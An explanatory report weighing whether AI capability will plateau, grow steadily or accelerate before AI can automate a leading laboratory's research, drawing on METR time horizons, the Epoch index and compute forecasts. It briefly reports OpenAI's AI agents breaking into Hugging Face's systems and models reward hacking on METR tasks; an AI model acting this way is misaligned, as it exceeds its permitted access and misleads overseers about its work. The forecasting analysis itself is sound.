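# Will AI progress stall before AI can do a leading laboratory's research? The rival views and the claims that would test them

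## What is in dispute: a plateau, steady growth or takeoff

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable models, already use their own models for part of this work and intend to use them for more. Researchers, economists and forecasters disagree about where that leads. Some expect AI capability to level off before AI can do the work of a leading laboratory's research staff. Others expect it to keep rising past that point at roughly its recent pace. Still others expect progress to speed up sharply once AI systems do the research themselves.

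*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of a sharp speed-up to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist who wrote in 1964 that an "intelligence explosion" would follow the first machine smarter than a human. The paper reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 for AI company staff, academics, officials and forecasters.

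### What a laboratory's research consists of

Toner and colleagues divide AI research between two jobs that overlap in practice. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, collect data and build the simulated environments in which models train.

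A single improvement needs most of these tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a company account of how its researchers use AI, someone first designs a change, then writes evaluations to judge the resulting model, builds the infrastructure to test the change at scale, catches bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and finally merges the change into a core training run if it has proved effective. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. OpenAI sorts its records into six phases from a list by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

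Some research tasks are much harder to automate than others. Toner and colleagues order them from engineering, through running experiments and proposing new ones, to strategy and leadership. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, illustrates a similar progression with an employee's career. A new hire repairs a broken export button, a more experienced colleague finds out why a network slows down under load, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says its model Claude already matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still falls well short of them in choosing goals.

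The dispute is about whether AI progress will stall before it reaches research-level automation, the point at which AI systems do all of this work, including choosing its direction, without human researchers. Research-level automation does not require them to raise money, hire staff or rent offices.

### The milestones on one scale

Companies and forecasters have named several points on the way to that threshold, defining them by the length of a task, the kind of work, or the amount of human direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic grades pieces of its own research on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "automated coder" for a system that could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. These points can be roughly compared by what people still have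 to do.

| Milestone | What AI systems do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 (Anthropic) | Large portions of a task | Direct the work closely |
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | Well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Define the tasks, set priorities, judge results |
| AL4, "leads" (Anthropic) | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Set the goal and supervise |
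| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | All of a leading developer's coding | Choose and judge the research |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI, planned for March 2028) | Research that advances deep learning and alignment (making AI systems follow human intentions) | Supervise |
| AL5 (Anthropic) | One piece of work from finding the problem to deploying the solution | Nothing within that piece of work |
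| Full automation of AI research | The entire research process | Nothing in the research itself |

The order in the middle of the table is approximate because an automation level describes one piece of work, while the automated coder and the automated researcher are whole systems. A company can have some work at AL4 while most of it is at lower levels. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached the intern milestone. In August 2026, Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 and none at AL5. Both companies relied on their own measurements.

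OpenAI's definition of its 2028 goal also matters for scoring forecasts. OpenAI describes a researcher that works "under human supervision", so it could announce success while people still choose the direction, which would fall short of research-level automation.

### Two questions and three positions

Public argument tends to merge the question of whether capability will stop growing before AI can automate research with the question of whether growth will accelerate once AI systems do most or all of the research. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that most people debate whether AI has hit a plateau, while people in Silicon Valley debate whether progress is exponential or faster.

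The answers lead to three positions. On the plateau view, AI capability growth slows to a near stop before AI can do a leading laboratory's research, even though developers are still trying to advance. On the steady-growth view, capability keeps rising at about its recent rate, possibly past that point, without a lasting acceleration. On the takeoff view, AI's own contribution to AI research makes growth keep accelerating, so that years of progress take months or less.

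In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the mechanism for takeoff. As AI systems get better at research, they add to the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. Past technologies had such loops too, since better chips run better chip-design tools, but they argue that AI differs because it could take over a growing share of the work in the loop, up to all of it. Four things work against takeoff: improvements get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps, such as long training runs, take time however capable the researcher is. Whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements depends on r, the returns to research effort.

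Steady growth could happen in more than one way. CSET's workshop report describes a case in which AI speeds up coding and experiments while people remain the bottleneck for everything else. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, the computer science rule that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall speed. In a related case, which the report calls the expanding pie, each round of automation exposes new kinds of work that only people can do. Progress might then be very fast, yet research-level automation might never arrive. The report also describes a "fizzle", in which AI does more and more of the research but the research yields too little to keep capability growing. A fizzle that sets in before full automation is a plateau by the definition above.

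### Who holds which view, and how firmly

At the CSET workshop, participants with strong opinions split into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress and then a plateau, with AI still short of human performance in at least some key areas. The workshop report does not say who was in either group. Anthropic includes a stall among its three possible futures, because more data and computing power might not give AI a great researcher's judgement, or chips and electricity might run short. But it considers a stall unlikely, since every capability it measures has so far kept following its curve.

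Several of the best-known sceptics of takeoff do not predict a plateau. The economist Noah Smith summarises their case on his blog, Noahpinion. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that an intelligence explosion is not imminent because AI automates only short chunks of research, research has diminishing returns, faster progress would need exponentially more money and computing power, and no acceleration is visible so far. Theo Jaffee makes a similar case from OpenAI's data. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but they find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. All these arguments are compatible with AI improving quickly for years. Smith himself thinks that the current steady rate would make AI superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years.

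Of the people Smith quotes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the most definite case for a takeoff. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming, where AI systems went from poor to better than the best people because they could check their answers and practise thousands of times. He expects algorithmic progress to become radically faster once AI matches the best human researchers, with each automated researcher doing about 50 times a person's weekly work. (Working at ten times human speed for 168 hours a week, instead of about 35, gives roughly that figure.) The comparison with mathematics is weak if good research depends on choosing questions that nobody can check quickly.

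Chan and colleagues make weaker claims: that a takeoff is possible, that existing evidence is consistent with it, and that governments should prepare for it. They also state that productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would trigger it. The 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic's own view lies between steady growth and takeoff. It thinks efficiency gains will most likely compound while people continue to set directions and judge results.

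New data may change these people's minds less than one would hope. Toner and colleagues found that each cluster had a ready explanation for contrary evidence. Someone who expects fast progress blames a model's failure at a simple task, such as using a mouse, on the software around the model and predicts a quick fix. When AI takes over another research task, someone who expects a plateau replies that the task was an easy one because it was clearly described and its result was simple to grade.

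### How far current methods can go

Much of the case for and against a plateau was already in place by May 2025, when Helen Toner, the first-named author of the CSET report, gave a talk called *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (Toner, 2025). She asked whether the field is on a good branch of the tree of possible technologies or will have to go back and try another. She asked this instead of the usual question, whether scale is enough, because developers have never simply enlarged the same model but keep adding new training methods and new kinds of data.

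In favour of the current branch, she pointed out that progress over the previous 10 to 15 years came from small and medium-sized improvements, so further progress may not need a great breakthrough. Research teams spend much of their effort looking for methods that bring gains at larger scale, and in 2025 they believed they had found several, including training models to reason and to act as agents. Commercial use also provides data for the next round of training.

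She listed invented facts, overconfidence and unreliability as points against it. A model might manage an impressive feat once but be unable to repeat it 95 times in 100. Models also had no good way to learn from experience on the job, so they relied almost entirely on their training data and their current input. And the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and was giving smaller returns.

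Toner thought one chart captured the disagreement. The chart, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plots models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Anthropic reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours. The model may finish them in far less time. In a passage that Ftrain reproduces, Anthropic explains that METR's figure of nearly five hours for an earlier model measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model runs.

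Optimists extended the trend on METR's chart and projected that AI would complete month-long tasks by 2030. Doubters answered that a 50% success rate has little practical use, and that the tasks were isolated pieces of software and reasoning work. Anthropic estimates that the doubling time for task length has since fallen from about seven months to about four, and says the trend looks the same at 80% reliability. So the objection about success rates is more about how capable models are today than how fast they improve. The objection about isolated tasks has held up better. Toner and colleagues still listed messy tasks and learning on the job as weaknesses in January 2026.

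### What would count as a plateau

The other widely used yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch AI gives Claude 2, from July 2023, a score of about 120. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has about 154, with Epoch AI putting the plausible range at 151.5 to 158.4. A rival with a score of 156 would therefore not be clearly better. The points have no natural unit, and a high score does not establish that a model can do a given job. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch's own staff. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. (Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, which it calls AECI.)

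Either yardstick can flatten without a plateau in AI progress, for example because the test is saturated. This means that models score close to the maximum, which is often a little under 100% because some questions contain errors. On SWE-bench, where models repair real bugs in open-source software, scores went from low single digits to saturation in two years, according to Anthropic, so the benchmark can no longer show further improvement. METR has a similar problem with its longest tasks and could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of 2026, reached "at least" 16 hours. But saturating a test does not prove that models can do research. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about these trends, allows that models might saturate METR's and Epoch's benchmarks without reaching human-level general ability.

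Slower growth is also different from a plateau. Suppose the 50% horizon is 16 hours. It would pass 160 hours, about a month of working time, in a little over a year if it doubled every four months, and in a little over three years if it doubled once a year. The slower pace would make a forecast based on four-month doublings about two years too early, but it would still contradict a forecast that the horizon would level off before 160 hours.

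Progress can also slow because people decide to slow it. In summer 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by a further 59.2%, but OpenAI's teams made up about 85% of the drop by using the idle machines for other models. A late release after such a decision is not evidence that the methods have stopped producing improvements, but it makes a plateau harder to recognise from outside, because a company with disappointing results could present the delay as caution.

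### Why faster researchers do not mean equally fast progress

Uplift is a person's or team's output with AI divided by their output without it. In a trial in early 2025, METR (2026) found that software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, an uplift of about 0.84. In a later round, the developers who returned took an estimated 18% less time, an uplift of about 1.2, though the range of uncertainty included no gain. METR suspects the true figure is higher, because the developers and tasks with the most to gain had dropped out.

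The speedup from AI shrinks at each step from a single task to a whole laboratory's progress. If a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and AI makes the coding eight times faster, the coding takes two and a half hours, the week's work takes 22.5 hours, and total output rises by a factor of about 1.8. The value of the work may also rise less than its speed. In a METR survey of AI users, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast but put the gain in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times (METR 2026).

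Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the figure to estimate that Anthropic's researchers as a whole produce more than twice as much as they would without coding agents. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

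Even if every researcher really produced twice as much, progress would not be twice as fast, because the laboratory would have the same number of chips for experiments, training runs would still take months, and some of the extra work would duplicate what colleagues were doing. For reasons like these, OpenAI expects its overall pace to lag behind its figures for code and experiments. The size of this gap is disputed. Anthropic's research staff estimated in March 2026 that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company has argued that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagrees, arguing that progress would far more than double if researchers worked 40 times as fast, and that working about five times as fast would probably be enough to double it.

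## What the capability trends show

By November 2026, neither METR's time horizons nor the Epoch Capabilities Index had flattened, which is good evidence that AI capability has not yet begun to plateau. It is much weaker evidence about the next two or three years, because the numbers would look nearly the same if growth were about to slow.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The professionals get the same instructions as the AI agent and know nothing else about the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer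 on its web page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Someone who already knew the project would usually need less time.

An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the chance of success at any task length. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve for one AI model as

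log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human working time, α is the model's general ability and β is how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂(t) = α/β. At 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by 1.39/β doublings.

METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These horizons are 3.4 doublings apart, so β is about 0.4, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by roughly a third. The model therefore still has about a 40% chance of success on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon.

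These chances reflect differences between tasks more than luck. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. When a model repeated a task, all its attempts had the same outcome 83% of the time, whereas independent attempts would have done so about 60% of the time.

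### The series so far

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and made new estimates for 14 models. The table gives the old and new estimates, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, enlarged suite |
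|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 h (5–66) |
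| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | – | at least 16 h |

METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026, so its current values for the older models differ somewhat from these January figures. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

METR published new estimates on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR found recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models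 can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither gives an uncertainty interval.

### How fast the horizon doubles

Three doubling times for the horizon are in common use. In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, eight if it doubles every four months, and about 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

Much of the difference comes from the fitted line's start date. METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days (about seven months) since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The four-month figure falls between the last two. The interval for the 131-day estimate is 107 to 161 days (3.5 to 5.3 months), so a reading of 3.6 months in November 2026 does not show that growth has sped up since then. METR's table has no interval for the 89-day estimate.

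The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. With the original suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. With the enlarged suite it was 131 days, although METR tested largely the same models, because estimated time horizons fell for GPT-4 versions and rose for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The software that runs the tests also has some effect, mixed with chance. When METR ran the old tasks in a new testing environment, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164.

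The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about ten times a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The November figures show no slowing yet, but a year of the predicted period remains.

### The Epoch index since 2024

The ECI draws on many more benchmarks and began rising faster at about the same time. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. It warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier rate is less reliable than the later one. Epoch AI also sees a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's horizons in October 2024.

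Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering), the best ECI score has risen at a steady 14 points a year. Epoch AI finds that models without such training gained only 6 points a year over the same period. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

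Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that each doubling of the 80% time horizon has coincided with a rise of about five ECI points. At that ratio, the horizon would double every 7.5 months if the index rose 8 points a year, every 4.3 months at 14 points, and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points. These doubling times closely match METR's slower and faster figures. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ratio comes from models that both measures cover, and both measures rely mainly on tasks with checkable answers.

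The trend since 2024 matters more to the dispute over takeoff than that year's jump, because takeoff requires growth that keeps accelerating. The public ECI series accelerated once and has since risen steadily. Epoch AI notes that the change coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, and a new training method is enough to explain it without AI contributing to research. The evidence for a second acceleration comes from inside one company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. TheZvi takes that finding very seriously in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but grants that the public models alone could be read as a single step up at Mythos with no other change of pace.

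### Why an exponential and an S-curve look alike

Suppose the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every D months. After t months it is

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/D)

An S-curve has a ceiling K and an inflection point t₀, the moment when the horizon is gaining the most hours per month. It can be written as

h(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − t₀)/D))

Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the horizon doubles every D months, as on the exponential. The S-curve then falls below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so it is 10% below at 10% of the ceiling and 50% below at half the ceiling. The next table shows this for an invented ceiling of 100 hours and a doubling time of four months.

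| Months from the inflection | Exponential (hours) | S-curve (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 12.5 | 11 |
| −8 | 25 | 20 |
| −4 | 50 | 33 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| +4 | 200 | 67 |
| +8 | 400 | 80 |
| +12 | 800 | 89 |

METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from about half the central estimate to more than twice it. With errors that large, one model's result is not enough to tell the two curves apart even at the inflection, when the slowdown is well under way. Results from several models distinguish the curves better, but the models are tested on the same tasks, so they share some of the error. A year after the inflection, the gap is ninefold, which is too large to miss.

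METR fits an exponential because it has seen no slowing, and because tiny changes in data from only the left side of an S-curve produce very different estimates of its ceiling. It also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that keeps accelerating and is closer to what a takeoff would produce. Both fit the data on models up to March 2025 much worse than the exponential did.

### An S-curve with a ceiling of about three and a half hours

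Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data anyway and found that the inflection had already passed. Their model is

h = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂)

where d is a model's release date, σ is the logistic function, δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and position, and γ is its ceiling. They used 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, with horizons from METR's original suite. The inflection came out at 6 June 2025.

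An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the models released on either side of that point can be used to estimate the ceiling. On the original suite, o3, released that April, scored 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, scored 109. A straight line between them passes through about 103 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date, so the ceiling is close to 205 minutes, just under three and a half hours. The fitted curve could give a slightly different ceiling, but its typical error is only about five minutes.

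Measured horizons have since exceeded that ceiling. In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, but the interval extended down to 110 minutes and so did not exclude the ceiling. In February, Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, with a lower bound of five. Part of the gap comes from the enlarged task suite, which gives most of the recent models longer horizons. Repeating the calculation with that suite's values for o3 and GPT-5 raises the ceiling to about 5.4 hours. Opus 4.6's central estimate is more than twice that, and Mythos Preview's "at least" 16 hours is about three times as high.

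The S-curve fitted so well partly because Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. If a curve gives ten times GPT-3.5's actual horizon of about 30 seconds, it is off by only four and a half minutes, and missing a 2025 model by an hour adds far more to the total error. METR works with logarithms, where a tenfold miss counts the same at any length. The S-curve's mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, therefore mainly reflects how closely it follows the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curve only on the data used to fit it.

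They also offer a second model, which has held up better. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b is the ability of the base model and r is what reasoning adds, which is zero for a model that does not reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ weight the two parts, and each part follows its own S-curve. Because the parts multiply, the total can keep growing exponentially while one flattens and the other starts to rise steeply. The fit places the base model's inflection point in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026. The fitted curve stays close to METR's exponential, with its seven-month doubling time, until July 2026 and then levels off.

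The results of early 2026 were above both paths. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 214 minutes would have given about six and a half hours by February, roughly half of Opus 4.6's figure. If the reported 3.6-month doubling is right, the predicted levelling off had still not appeared by November. But Ge and colleagues present their curves as a warning that forecasts are fragile, and they regard continued exponential growth as plausible. Their underlying argument is that growth since 2024 has depended on one breakthrough, reasoning, and will need another. Epoch AI's finding that models without reasoning gained less than half as many points a year fits the first part, but curves fitted to past horizons cannot settle whether another breakthrough will come.

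### From 16 hours to a work month

Extrapolating the horizon from 16 hours to a work month gives dates up to about a year apart, depending on the doubling time. A work month is about 167 hours (2,000 working hours a year divided by 12), so reaching it takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)). Counting from the end of March 2026, the horizon would reach a work month in late January 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, in mid-May 2027 if it doubles every four months, and in late January 2028 if it doubles every 196 days, the average since 2019.

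The starting value is just as uncertain. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was between 8.5 and 55 hours, the dates spread over almost two years. That range of horizons is narrower in relative terms than METR's interval for Opus 4.6.

| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | 89 days each | 4 months each | 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | April 2027 | September 2027 | July 2028 |
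| 16 hours | 3.4 | January 2027 | May 2027 | January 2028 |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | August 2026 | October 2026 | February 2027 |

The November results allow a first check. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, about five months after the starting date. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon would by then have reached about 54 hours with 89-day doublings, 39 hours with four-month doublings and 28 hours with 196-day doublings. The November estimate of a work week, or about 40 hours, fits the four-month pace best. A 55-hour start with either of the faster rates now looks wrong, because it would have put the horizon at a work month by October. The match is tentative, because 16 hours was a lower bound and the November estimate uses different tasks.

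At the reported 3.6 months per doubling, 40 hours in September would grow to a work month by about mid-April 2027. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted in March 2025 that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years, so on this reckoning the prediction would come true about three years early. A result well below 100 hours in mid-2027 would mean growth had slowed considerably.

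### What the horizon leaves uncertain

METR can only find the top of a model's range if the suite contains tasks that the model fails. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the results did little to limit the upper end of its interval. In the enlarged suite, 31 tasks take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths are estimates. Enlarging the suite did lower the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But with so few long tasks, a handful of results can still move a leading model's horizon by hours.

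Cheating makes this worse. A model sometimes gets a passing score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's staff look for such attempts and correct the scores. They could reasonably count a cheating attempt as a failure, or exclude it because the model might have solved the task without cheating. For a model that cheats often on long tasks, the two choices can give very different horizons.

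Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the suite still has plenty of room at 80% or 95% success. Horizons are much shorter at those levels. Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours. If the curve fitted to Opus 4.5 held up to 95%, that model's horizon would be about two minutes. METR replies that measuring horizons at very high success rates would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the results. The choice of success rate matters less for the trend, which is similar at 50% and 80%.

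Equal jumps in the horizon may also not be equal gains in ability. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the AI models' own results, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This has little effect on METR's published trend, because its values track the models' estimated ability almost perfectly. That may not hold for longer tasks, since Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks beyond the current limit of about 30 hours should get harder at the same rate. The horizon could rise quickly without much progress if difficulty hardly increases between a week and a month, or stall while AI keeps improving if difficulty increases steeply.

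### Saturated benchmarks

A saturated benchmark cannot show that progress has plateaued or accelerated. On a logistic curve like METR's, if a gain in ability lifts a model's score from 50% to 90%, a second gain of the same size adds fewer than nine points. The earlier steep rise is not evidence of acceleration, because steady improvement in ability makes the score rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

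FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems. Once a model solves nearly all the problems in its hardest tier, Tier 4, even a far better model can score only a few points higher. The same is true of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests. Epoch AI's study of whether progress has sped up puts FrontierMath, easier mathematics tests and competition problems on one scale, so that the harder tests can still measure progress after models have solved nearly all of the easier ones. The ECI works in a similar way. Such an index can keep rising as long as people keep writing tests that the best models fail.

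### The work that the trends leave out

Harder tests are easiest to write when a program can check the answers. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin draws on METR's own account to list ways its tasks differ from real work. Few of the tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource, and none involve other people or AI agents. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. If those people were all too slow by the same factor, every time horizon would be shorter than METR estimated, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error varied with task length, which is hard to rule out because so few of the longest tasks have been timed with people.

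The missing kinds of work matter more for research-level automation. Naam finds that the 80% horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google is measured in minutes. METR has begun to test some of the missing kinds of work directly. In its November update, it asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Newsroom America reports that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even as their horizon on checkable tasks continued to double.

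## Whether compute, data or training methods will run out

The trends do not show whether growth will slow, so the case for a plateau depends on what might cause one. AI developers improve their models by using more computing power (compute), finding more or better training data, and inventing better training methods. Growth in compute will probably slow, perhaps as early as 2027, but by most estimates that would slow progress without ending it. For progress to plateau, data or new methods would also have to run out, and the evidence for that weakened during 2026.

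### Compute and the money to pay for it

The world's supply of AI compute grew about a thousandfold between the start of 2022 and the spring of 2026, or nearly fivefold a year, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Much of the growth came from reserves that can be used only once. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and they could switch quickly to chips for AI.

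The cost of a leading developer's largest training system also rose, from roughly $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–35 billion in 2026, while the compute available for training one model grew about 14-fold. Two more increases of that size would require systems costing about $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies already invest a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did together.

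Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two reasons to expect slower growth in compute. When a project costs hundreds of billions of dollars and nobody knows what it will earn, investors prefer to build part of it and see how the product sells before deciding whether to continue. Larger projects also take longer from the first decision to a finished product, and a shortage of electricity would add to the delay.

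*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that training compute will stop growing at its current pace around 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Growth would then be three to four times slower, so repeating the increase from the first six or so years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. That slower rate is close to what better chips alone would provide. Another forum post, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, estimates the gain from hardware at about 1.4 times a year. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in just under seven years, compared with 21 months at the pace of 2024 to 2026.

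The exception for commercial success is a large one. OpenAI argues that investment produces better models, which attract more customers, whose payments fund more investment. A participant in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* pointed out that this works only if the value of the models rises as fast as their cost. If a model that completes tasks twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, revenue cannot keep up with compute costs that more than double. The participant thought that assumption was too simple, and it may well be, since a model that finishes a whole project could be worth far more than one that finishes half. The argument from money would have failed if the largest training runs were still growing almost fourfold a year in 2030.

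Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", and he thinks that scale was always an expensive way to make progress. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast, he said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. As a formula, this is roughly

error = k · C^(−0.05)

where C is compute and k is a constant. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 11% of the error. Halving it would take more than ten years at the pace of 2024 to 2026, and about 41 years if only chips improved. Ord grants that the relationship has held across many orders of magnitude. But error is not the same as ability, and a small fall in error can accompany a large gain in what a model can do.

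Reinforcement learning has supplied much of the recent progress, and Ord thinks it has limited room left to grow. In the discussion thread he estimated that developers could increase the compute they use for it about tenfold before it matched the compute used for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They could afford perhaps another tenfold increase after that. Models can also do better by working longer on each problem, but this makes every answer more expensive, and benchmark results that leave out cost may not show the added expense.

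Ord expected only a little slowing in 2026 and accepted that researchers might find something new to scale, so the results of 2026 are compatible with both his view and the view that no slowdown is coming. The years 2027 and 2028 will be a better test. Ord will have been wrong if the ECI is still rising 14 points a year at the end of 2028 without a steep rise in the cost of running the models.

### How far better algorithms could make up the difference

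Better algorithms let a developer reach the same level of ability with less compute. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* puts this gain at about threefold a year. Multiplied by 1.4 for better hardware, that means effective compute (compute adjusted for efficiency) would grow 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years, even if investment in AI grew no faster than the economy.

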